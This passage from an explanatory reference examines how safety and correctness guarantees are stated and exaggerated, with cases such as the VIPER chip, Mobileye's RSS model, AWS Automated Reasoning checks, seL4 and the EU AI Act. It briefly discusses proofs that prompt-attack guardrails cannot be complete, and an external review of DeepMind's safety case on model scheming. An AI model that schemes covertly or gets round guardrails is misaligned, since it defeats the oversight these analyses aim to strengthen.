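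Even if the conclusion were correct, it would establish only that some successful prompt exists, not how often attacks succeed or how hard they are to find. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt. The result doesn't rule out fixed safeguards that also block many harmless requests, or limits on what an AI system can do after an attack succeeds. Vassilev also says it applies only to systems that contain information worth protecting.

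NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly. This is good advice because attackers have repeatedly defeated guardrails in practice. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. But the proof adds little support for the advice, because a set of guardrails is still finite after each update, so the theorem still applies to it.

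*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one. This holds for any definition of "dangerous" that depends on what a program does and fits some programs but not others. A finite list of forbidden programs always misses some dangerous ones. However, a guardrail can block every dangerous program if it may also block some harmless ones. A gatekeeper that runs only programs with a valid proof of safety does this, but it also rejects safe programs that nobody has proved safe.

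## How guarantees are repeated in marketing, the press and law

Most buyers, reporters and legislators see a shortened version of a guarantee rather than the full theorem. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn points out that a formal theorem must state its assumptions, as the "if" part of an "if … then" statement, while advertisements and other informal summaries can easily omit them. Cohn had carried out the main proofs about VIPER, a British microprocessor that its promoters described as proved.

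### How to trace a claim

1. Copy the exact sentence from each document that repeats the claim, such as the abstract, the press release, the product page and the policy paper. Note who wrote it and when.
2. Find the theorem or test result behind the claim, and restate it with its conditions.
3. For each document, write down what object the claim is about, what property the object has, how often the property holds, and under which conditions.
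4. Compare each document with the one before it and mark what has changed.
5. Compare the dates. A claim that is older than the proof can't be based on it.
6. Find out whether the people who knew the conditions told the people who relied on the claim.

Repeating a guarantee can change what it is said to cover, as well as its conditions. For example, the proofs by Claude covered 239 entry points, but the headlines referred to 123 libraries. Every summary must leave something out, but this does harm only if a missing condition could fail to hold in use and make the summary false.

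### VIPER: from a partial proof to a lawsuit

Scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER in the 1980s for uses such as aircraft and nuclear plant control. They kept it simple so that proofs would be feasible, and described it at four levels of detail:

1. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and registers.
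2. The major-state level divides each instruction into a sequence of events.
3. The block level describes units such as the one that does arithmetic, and how they exchange data.
4. The gate level is the circuit design.

A proof that the circuit design meets the top-level specification has to connect level 4 to level 1. Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, proved that level 2 correctly implements level 1. The proof took six months and over a million elementary inferences, according to *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), a review for NASA. But the two levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover what that unit calculates.

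Cohn then tried to connect level 3 directly to level 1. The attempt produced a description of what the block model does for each instruction, but Cohn never proved that these results match the top level, because resources were short and nobody had developed the necessary theory of bit strings. RSRE checked the last link, between levels 4 and 3, with a form of simulation called "intelligent exhaustion". Brock and Hunt did not accept this as a proof, partly because nobody had verified that the test patterns covered every case.

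The top-level specification also left out what happens when the memory fails to respond, although stopping in that case was one of VIPER's safety features, and what happens when an operator resets the chip. Nobody had proved that the specification's operation labelled "addition" corresponds to adding ordinary whole numbers.

The public claims were much simpler:

| Source | Claim | What changed |
|---|---|---|
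| Cohn's completed proof, 1987 | Level 2 implements level 1 in normal operation | |
| Paper by two of the designers, 1987 | Formal methods "prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification" | The proof now reaches the gates, and the missing links have disappeared |
| Advertisement for seminars, 1988 | "a proof that the chip conforms to it" | The design has become a physical chip |
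| RSRE's director, late 1980s | "a proven correct design" | "Conforms to its specification" has become "correct" |

The dates also show how weakly the proofs supported the claims. Manufacture had begun before Cambridge started work on level 2, and advertising had begun before it started on level 3. Cohn found errors in the models that the actual chips did not have, including a check for illegal instructions that examined the previous instruction instead of the current one. This meant that the proofs were only informally connected to the chips.

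Cohn's critical report came out in May 1988. Charter Technologies, which held the commercial licence for VIPER, said it did not see the findings until mid-1989. By then an Australian company, Teknis, was building a railway signalling system around the chip. In July 1990, Teknis threatened legal action for misrepresentation, according to a *Computer Weekly* article reproduced in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990). The ministry replied that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words".

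In January 1991, Charter sued the ministry, alleging negligent misrepresentation of the chip's capabilities and its market. An article from *The Independent*, reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), describes what followed. The ministry denied the allegations and required Charter to post £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading in May and dropped the case, so no court ruled on what "proven" meant. Charter's managing director, Digby Dyke, blamed the losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. Dyke had also written the 1988 advertisement in the table, so Charter had helped to spread the claim it later complained about.

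A junior defence minister defended VIPER in Parliament that May. According to Hansard (1991), the minister described a "debate among theoreticians" about the word "proved". The minister also said that nobody had found an error in the design and that VIPER was still the best processor available for safety-critical uses. The ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical system of its own, although three years earlier it had expected to put the processor in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

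MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, also sees a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". This explains only part of the dispute. The designers did have more confidence in exhaustive simulation than Brock and Hunt did, but even if simulation counts as proof, the link between levels 3 and 1 was unfinished, so the claim about the gates was false.

VIPER may well have been an unusually reliable chip. Brock and Hunt conclude that it "has not been formally verified", but they report extensive simulation and informal checking, and they admire the project. John Kershaw, who led it, wrote in a foreword to their report that the team was confident in the chip because of "careful (but informal) argument, simulation, and testing", a description that would have been accurate in an advertisement.

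### Mobileye's model of a blameless car

Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, published a safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) accept that no car can guarantee to avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one swerves into it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, where "cause" means breaking the model's rules. The rules formalise the legal duty to take reasonable care, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind.

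Suppose a car is following another at speed $v_r$, and the one in front is travelling at $v_f$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b$, while the front car brakes at no more than $B$. The smallest safe gap is

$$v_r\,\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last is the braking distance of the front car, which gives the rear car extra room.

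If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ m/s², the gap is

$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ metres}$$

The proof is by induction over time. The car starts from a safe situation. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car must respond as the rule requires, which prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the gap is 5 metres too short. In the worst case that the rule permits, the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. The theorem no longer guarantees that the rear car will avoid a crash, though it would stop with about 40 centimetres to spare if it kept a steady speed during the half-second before braking, instead of accelerating.

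The proof assumes a limit on how hard the car in front can brake, which the rear car can't determine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and write that the proof "breaks" if the limit is wrong. A very high limit would make the assumption safer but the driving more cautious. With no limit, the car must treat everything ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows to 65.4 metres. They therefore want regulators to choose the value.

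This is a sensible way to share a road, but it changes what the guarantee means. If the regulator chooses 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10, the rear car can follow every rule and still hit it. RSS doesn't blame the rear car for that crash, but its passengers may be just as badly hurt. A court might also decide that a careful driver would have left more room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their rules to match how people interpret the duty of care, which can't be proved mathematically.

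Another objection, from *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that nobody can derive the rules' logical consequences because Mobileye did not state them in formal logic. This goes too far, since the induction above derives an important consequence by ordinary mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since used a theorem prover to confirm that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel. It also turns the model into a program and uses simulations to look for cases where a car's behaviour departs from the model.

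The theorem covers driving decisions and assumes that the sensors, brakes and software work. Mobileye makes a separate statistical argument for the sensors. The company's target is at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate it gives for human drivers. Confirming this by testing alone would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that their approach needs only about 100,000 hours of recorded data, because at least two independent systems detect each object.

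If two systems each make a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, and their errors are independent, both will err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if fog causes a tenth of each system's errors and always affects both, they will err together about once in 320,000 hours.

The paper's summary keeps some of these limits. It guarantees that the car will cause no accidents "from a Planning perspective", which excludes sensing errors. It handles those separately. *Algorithmic Ethics* says more briefly that there would be no accidents if all cars followed the rules. This is true only if following the rules includes never braking harder than the assumed limit. A driver who sees a child run into the road will probably brake as hard as the car allows, which may exceed that limit.

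### Amazon's 99 per cent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which looks for false statements in the answers of language models. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates it with an assistant that answers questions about mortgages:

1. The customer uploads a document with the bank's rules for approving mortgages.
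2. The service translates the document into logical rules about variables such as the credit score and the down payment. The customer can inspect, test and correct them.
3. When the assistant answers a question, the service translates the question and the answer into logic too.
4. A program checks the translated answer against the translated rules. The answer is "valid" if it is correct under the rules, "invalid" if it is not, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false depending on further assumptions.

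Only the fourth step is a proof, and it can't show that either translation is faithful. If the bank requires a down payment of at least 5 per cent and the service translates this as "more than 5 per cent", the program will produce a valid proof of a wrong answer, that someone with exactly 5 per cent does not qualify. The same thing happens if the document is out of date.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate, and referred to expert-created policies. By the full launch in August 2025, the service was drafting the policy from an uploaded document, and AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" and "provable assurance" in the same sentence. AWS was still using the percentage in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

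The 99 per cent figure presumably describes the whole process, including the translations, because a valid proof can't be 99 per cent accurate. AWS did not explain in its launch post how it measured the figure or which documents it used. AWS also said "up to", which makes the figure a maximum, so a customer with a vague policy document could get a much lower result and the claim would still be true.

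AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) is a little more specific and refers to accuracy "at detecting correct responses". This still has at least two possible meanings. Suppose an assistant gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the service approves 891 of the correct ones:

- If the figure is the share of correct answers that the service approves, it is 99 per cent however many wrong answers also get through. It could approve all 100.
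- If the figure is the share of approved answers that are correct, then 99 per cent means that nine wrong answers get through.

A bank would mainly want to know how many wrong answers the service approves, and should ask AWS for that number on documents like the bank's.

Some promotional material does state the limits. HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), which appears to reproduce an AWS blog post, explains that the method needs precise rules, can't handle ambiguous situations and is unsuitable for decisions that require human judgement. It also offers "mathematical proof of policy adherence", which is more accurately a proof that the translated answer adheres to the translated policy.

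The service can still help people find mistakes in an answer or in the policy, because it identifies the rule that the answer breaks. Customers can save test questions and rerun them after every change, and they can set a minimum confidence level for translations. These features help manage the risk of mistranslation, but the process as a whole is still not a proof.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

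Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, perform consistently throughout their lifetime, and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

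None of this requires a proof. A company could offer robustness certificates as evidence, but it would still have to argue that the certified radius suits the system's purpose. For example, a certificate for changes of a third of a grey level is little evidence that a camera will work in rain.

Policy documents can make the requirement sound stronger than it is. A European Commission text describes the rules for high-risk systems, including those on robustness, as ensuring that AI systems on the EU market are "safe, transparent, and reliable". The rules require an appropriate level of robustness, which is restated here as safety, much as "conforms to its specification" was restated as "correct" for VIPER.

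The requirement does not apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it includes Article 15, which is in section 2.

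The delay was partly to allow time for the European standards that will turn general requirements into specific ones. Some of these went out for public consultation in spring 2026, and others were in the final stages of approval. Once the EU officially recognises a standard, authorities will presume that a system which meets it also meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. This presumption is legal and doesn't turn test results into a mathematical guarantee.

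The word "certified" can mislead because a certificate in EU product law is different from a robustness certificate. It is a document in which an approved body states that a product meets certain requirements, usually after reviewing tests and paperwork. For many high-risk systems, the AI Act lets providers do the assessment themselves. A buyer who reads "certified robust" should ask who issued the certificate and what it covers.

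### Technical standards and aviation guidance

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods, which use mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A company that follows it has used a recognised method, but the result depends on the property, the range of inputs and the network that the company chose. Without those details, a reader cannot tell what, if anything, "assessed under ISO/IEC 24029-2" guarantees.

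The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, comes closer to asking for guarantees. In its guidance on machine learning, it asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on how well a model will perform on data it has not seen. Such a bound is a statistical guarantee, and EASA treats it as one part of a larger body of evidence, which also covers how the applicant collected the data, trained the model and tested the finished system. Applicants can use formal methods to provide some of this evidence.

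Procurement rules can also give companies a reason to exaggerate. In 1991, during Charter's dispute with the Ministry of Defence, the ministry's new standard for safety-critical equipment appeared to favour mathematically proven designs, according to *The Independent*. If a contract requires a "proven" design, the buyer needs someone who can tell a complete proof from a partial one.

### Advertising law

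Consumer law usually requires evidence, but how much depends on what the advertisement claims. Under a US Federal Trade Commission policy from the 1980s, advertisers need a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they make it. If they also say what kind of support they have, as in "tests prove", they need at least that much. By the same logic, a company that advertises a product as "mathematically proven safe" should have a proof that the product is safe as customers will understand the word, and a proof of a narrower property may not be enough.

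The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices lets courts and authorities require traders to produce evidence for factual claims. Even when every fact in an advertisement is correct, it can be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect what they buy. A trader who advertises guaranteed safety could therefore break the rules even if the theorem behind the claim is valid.

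These rules would have helped little in the VIPER dispute, because the directive protects consumers, and the buyers of specialised chips are businesses. Business customers mostly have to rely on their contracts and on the law of misrepresentation, as Charter tried to do. They can protect themselves better by writing the guaranteed property, and the conditions under which it holds, into the contract.

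The delivery robot's makers could truthfully advertise that a theorem covers its braking. The claim "Mathematically proven never to hit a pedestrian" would be much harder to defend, because the robot could still hit a fast jogger.

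## How to report a guarantee honestly

Sellers and journalists can repeat a guarantee's conditions only if its authors have written them down where others will find them. Researchers and engineers already have several ways to do this, but each leaves something out.

### seL4's list of assumptions

seL4 is an operating system kernel, the program at the core of a computer that controls what all the others may do. Machine-checked proofs show that about 10,000 lines of its code do exactly what a formal specification requires. For some processors and settings, the proofs also cover the compiled program and security properties, such as that no program can change data without permission.

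The project lists the conditions on a separate web page, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, for readers who know nothing about formal verification. The list is especially useful because it explains how well founded each assumption is:

- The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. People have reviewed this code by hand.
- One part of the proof, about how the kernel accesses its own memory, relies on a list of conditions that people drew up. Readers have to trust that the list is complete.
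- On some processors, a tool verifies the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- The confidentiality proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could leak. The project knows that this is false. A program might still learn a secret from how long another program takes to run.

Few authors admit so openly that one of their assumptions is false. The confidentiality proof still holds for the channels in the model.

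The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. This is the project's own account, but it suggests the list of assumptions is a good guide to where defects occur. The project still tests the verified code, partly to check the specification, because proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", according to seL4's summary of the proofs.

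The main difficulty for users is that the proved properties depend on the processor and settings, so they have to look up their configuration in a separate list. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 does not give anyone a verified kernel, and that building on a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified. The list of assumptions also includes little about how an operator would notice that an assumption had failed.

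### NIST's guidelines on privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, described earlier for trained models, also applies to published statistics. NIST gives the example of a software seller who promises that nobody will be able to identify anyone in a database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) contains NIST's advice on judging such claims.

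The 2023 draft by Near and Darais presents everything a privacy guarantee depends on as a pyramid. At the top are the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ and the "unit of privacy", which defines what counts as one person's data. Lower levels include the algorithm, the correctness of the code, data security, the threat model and how the organisation collects data. Each level depends on those below it. If somebody steals the raw data, for example, the guarantee is worthless, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

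The protection a given $\varepsilon$ provides depends on the unit of privacy, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a coffee stand publishes sales statistics with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the unit is a customer, one customer's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. If the unit is a single purchase, the data of a customer who made 30 purchases could change it by a factor of up to $e^{3}$, or about 20.

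Near and Darais also label common mistakes as "privacy hazards". One is choosing a large $\varepsilon$, which may not give meaningful privacy. They report that many organisations have used values between 1 and 20. At 20, one person's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 485 million.

The draft describes itself as a first step towards a standard that would prescribe settings and allow certification, so that buyers would not have to understand the details. A similar standard would be harder to write for safety. Researchers largely agree on what differential privacy means, but every paper on safe robots can define its own safe set.

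### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist about their paper. One question is whether the paper gives "the full set of assumptions" and a complete proof for each theoretical result. For *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), a paper on preventing image generators from producing unsafe pictures, the answer was "N/A" because the paper proves no theorems. Readers can learn from that one line that its safety claims are experimental.

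The accompanying guidelines tell authors to state or reference all assumptions in the theorem itself, include important ones in the abstract and introduction, and consider how the assumptions might fail in practice. Doing all this would prevent many of the omissions described earlier.

However, authors assess their own papers, and the checklist has no questions about the trusted base or whether the experiments met the theorem's assumptions. Vignola and colleagues could truthfully say that they stated the assumptions of their theorem on safe learning, even though their main simulations used far fewer samples than the theorem requires.

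### Safety cases

A guarantee usually covers only one of the many properties that matter when deciding whether to use a system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format made up of claims, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

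For a delivery robot, the top claim might be that it is safe enough to deliver parcels in one district. A supporting claim might be that the robot is never moving when it touches anyone, supported by Mitsch and colleagues' theorem. Claims about the brakes, the camera and people's walking speeds would need measurements as evidence. If the camera later turns out to miss people in the rain, the engineers can trace which conclusions no longer hold.

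Lee and colleagues explain that safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where designs are stable and engineers know how parts fail. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that use it. A safety case for an AI system may therefore go out of date without anyone noticing.

### What outside reviewers found in a safety case

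*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that causing such harm would require both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that the model lacked at least one of these.

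The reviewers praised the clear structure but could not work out exactly what the main claim covered:

- The safety case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
- It did not say whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
- It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
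- It did not say whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

The reviewers also looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This is good evidence against the premise that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. The reviewers' other main example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty software in 2012, but that is less than half the amount in their definition of severe harm.

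The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the missing information may exist. They also applied the standards for a deployment decision, which would be too strict if the document was only research. But their experience shows that outsiders can find important gaps with modest effort. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

### Four recommendations for authors

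Li and colleagues, whose survey found few stated assumptions about sensors and neural networks, make four recommendations:

1. Say whether the guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, describe the shape and size of the set of allowed starting states, and how the results change with its size.
2. State what the guarantee requires of sensors and perception, such as a maximum delay or a minimum rate of detecting pedestrians. Show how the results change if these requirements become looser or tighter.
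3. Describe the neural network with a few numbers, such as how sharply its output can change, how well its stated probabilities match its accuracy, and the limits of the conditions it can handle.
4. Report uncertainty in a fixed form. Name each source of randomness, give an acceptable risk for each, and combine them in the nested statement with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ introduced earlier.

A simple calculation can show how results change. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example is moving at a steady 1.5 m/s and its camera data are 0.3 seconds old. In that time, a person walking at 2 m/s could have come 0.6 metres closer, and the robot has moved 0.45 metres. The robot therefore needs a gap of about 4.2 metres, instead of 3.1, before it can accelerate. With a few such figures, a buyer could see how much camera delay the robot can tolerate.

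The numbers about the network are less useful to a buyer, because a limit on how sharply its output can change does not show that it recognises wheelchair users. Li and colleagues also suggest benchmarks that change only the network, which would show whether a guarantee depends on one particular network design.

Reporting uncertainty in a fixed format helps because a simple bound can hide a risk. If a paper assumes gusts of at most 10 m/s, a reader can't tell whether stronger gusts are impossible or merely rare.

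### A reporting form

The following form is this reference's own synthesis of these practices, and not an existing standard.

| Field | What to write | Based mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact model, code and settings, and where people will use them | Barrett and colleagues |
| Property | One sentence in plain words, then the formal statement | seL4 |
| Strength and time horizon | Whether the property holds always, with some probability or on average; from which starting states; and for how long | Li and colleagues |
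| Assumptions | Every condition, marked "proved", "tested" or "believed" | seL4 |
| Trusted base | The unproved software, hardware and models that the proof relies on | seL4 |
| Hazards not covered | Known kinds of harm that could happen while the property remained true | Barrett and colleagues |
| If an assumption fails | What the system may then do, and whether any part of the guarantee survives | NeurIPS checklist |
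| How anyone would notice | The measurement that would reveal the failure, how long it would take, and who would act on it | Barrett and colleagues |

"Proved" means a reader can check a proof of the assumption, and "tested" means somebody has measured it under conditions stated on the form. "Believed" covers everything else. Authors should also list any assumption they know to be false, as the seL4 project does, and explain what the guarantee still covers.

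### The form filled in

Brogat-Motte and colleagues' paper on learning safe control plans, or "controls", is a good test, because its abstract is much simpler than its theorem.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | The published algorithm, tested on one simulated machine that moves in two dimensions. The authors would add the version of the code. |
| Property | At any given moment in a run, the machine is probably inside the safe region. Formally, $\Pr[X_u(t) \in S] \ge 1-\varepsilon$ for every control $u$ that the algorithm tries and every time $t$ in the run, where $X_u(t)$ is the machine's state and $S$ is the safe region. |
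| Strength and time horizon | A probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at each separate moment, with high confidence over the data used for learning. It covers one run from the usual starting conditions, after which somebody resets the machine. |
| Assumptions | The first control is safe and brings the machine to a place where a reset is possible: believed. The bounds on the complexity of the safety and reset probabilities are correct: believed. There are enough runs for each control: believed, because the theorem contains an unspecified constant. |
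| Trusted base | The simulator, the program and its arithmetic. On a real machine, also the sensors that show where it is. |
| Hazards not covered | Brief departures from the safe region, which could happen in every run. Harm inside the region. Controls that the method has not certified. |
| If an assumption fails | If a complexity bound is too low, the algorithm may run an unsafe control and classify it as safe. If a bound is too high, learning is slower but the guarantee still holds. |
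| How anyone would notice | Repeat one control many times and count how often the machine is outside the region at a given moment. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 20 runs in 200 could be outside. If 40 were, the guarantee would almost certainly have failed. |

The form shows two problems that the abstract does not. No assumption is marked "tested", so anyone who wants to use the method on a real machine has to test the assumptions first. And the check in the last row detects a failure only after the machine has left the safe region many times. Engineers could reduce the danger by drawing the safe region well inside the limits at which harm begins.

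The abstract has room for only a small part of this. It should give the property, its strength and the conditions that are most likely to fail:

| Original abstract | Revision |
|---|---|
| The method learns the dynamics while "ensuring system trajectories remain within predefined safe regions". It "requires only mild smoothness assumptions" and an initial set of safe controls. | Each control our algorithm tries has, with high confidence, a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of keeping the system in the safe region at any given moment (not throughout a run), provided that we have an initial safe control, resets, enough runs per control and valid bounds on the complexity of the safety and reset probabilities. |

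The revision is less elegant, but it still describes a useful result, because few methods guarantee anything about a machine whose equations of motion nobody knows.

### Page limits, rivals and readers who skip conditions

Li and colleagues suggest that page limits may explain why some papers omit assumptions. Page limits justify moving details out of the main text, but not omitting them from the paper. The completed form takes up about a page and can go in an appendix, where NeurIPS already allows proofs. The revised sentence in the abstract has fewer than 60 words.

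Authors may also worry about losing to rivals who claim more. NeurIPS promises in its checklist to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, but this does not bind customers, investors or journalists. Openness can also attract criticism that companies avoid by publishing nothing. Google DeepMind received a long list of objections because it had published its safety case, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that reviews like theirs could discourage publication. Individual authors can't solve this problem, but conferences and customers can greatly reduce it by requiring everyone to fill in the same form, so that a blank field looks worse than an awkward answer.

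Many readers will skip the form, so authors should put the most important condition in the same sentence as the claim. Anyone who copies the claim is then likely to copy the condition too. For the drone in Yun and colleagues' simulation, "stays below three metres if its equations of motion are exact" is harder to misuse than "provably safe".

### Claiming too little

Authors can also claim too little. If a kernel's developers wrote only that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave, they would be right, but buyers would have no reason to prefer their kernel to one without proofs. seL4's record suggests that the difference between kernels with and without proofs can be large. Underclaiming can also waste effort, for example if engineers repeatedly test code that a proof already covers and neglect the start-up code, where defects are more likely.

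A long list of caveats can have the same effect if it gives them all equal weight. The seL4 project mentions that a cosmic ray could change a computer's memory and invalidate the proof's predictions, but discusses this separately from the main list and points out that ordinary testing doesn't help against cosmic rays either. A buyer comparing two kernels can ignore that risk, but not the risk that a device will overwrite the kernel's memory.

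Authors should state the full strength of what they have proved. Mitsch and colleagues' theorem holds even if obstacles move maliciously, up to a maximum speed. Describing their robot only as "safe in our tests" would avoid exaggeration but omit this guarantee, which is the most valuable part of the result.

### What reviewers, buyers and regulators could require

Peer reviewers could ask authors to remove "guaranteed safe" from an abstract unless the same sentence defines "safe" and gives the guarantee's main condition. They could also ask whether the experiments used the algorithm in the theorem and met the theorem's assumptions. If an assumption is marked "believed", reviewers should ask for evidence or for an analysis of what happens if it is wrong. They should not count the mark itself against the paper, or authors will stop using it.

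Buyers could require a completed form for the exact version and settings they will use, and make it part of the contract. The contract could require the seller to update the form whenever the model or code changes. Buyers can also test some assumptions better than the seller can. A town that wants delivery robots, for example, can measure how fast people walk, run and cycle on its own pavements.

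Regulators could require more when a failure could do more harm. For a slow parcel robot, the form and some test results might be enough. For a system that could cause severe harm, Barrett and colleagues recommend a record of all known hazards, a limited period of validity, and a list of changes that would invalidate the safety case. They also recommend letting trusted outside reviewers run their own tests. Companies could keep some evidence confidential but would have to disclose that it exists and explain its role in the argument.
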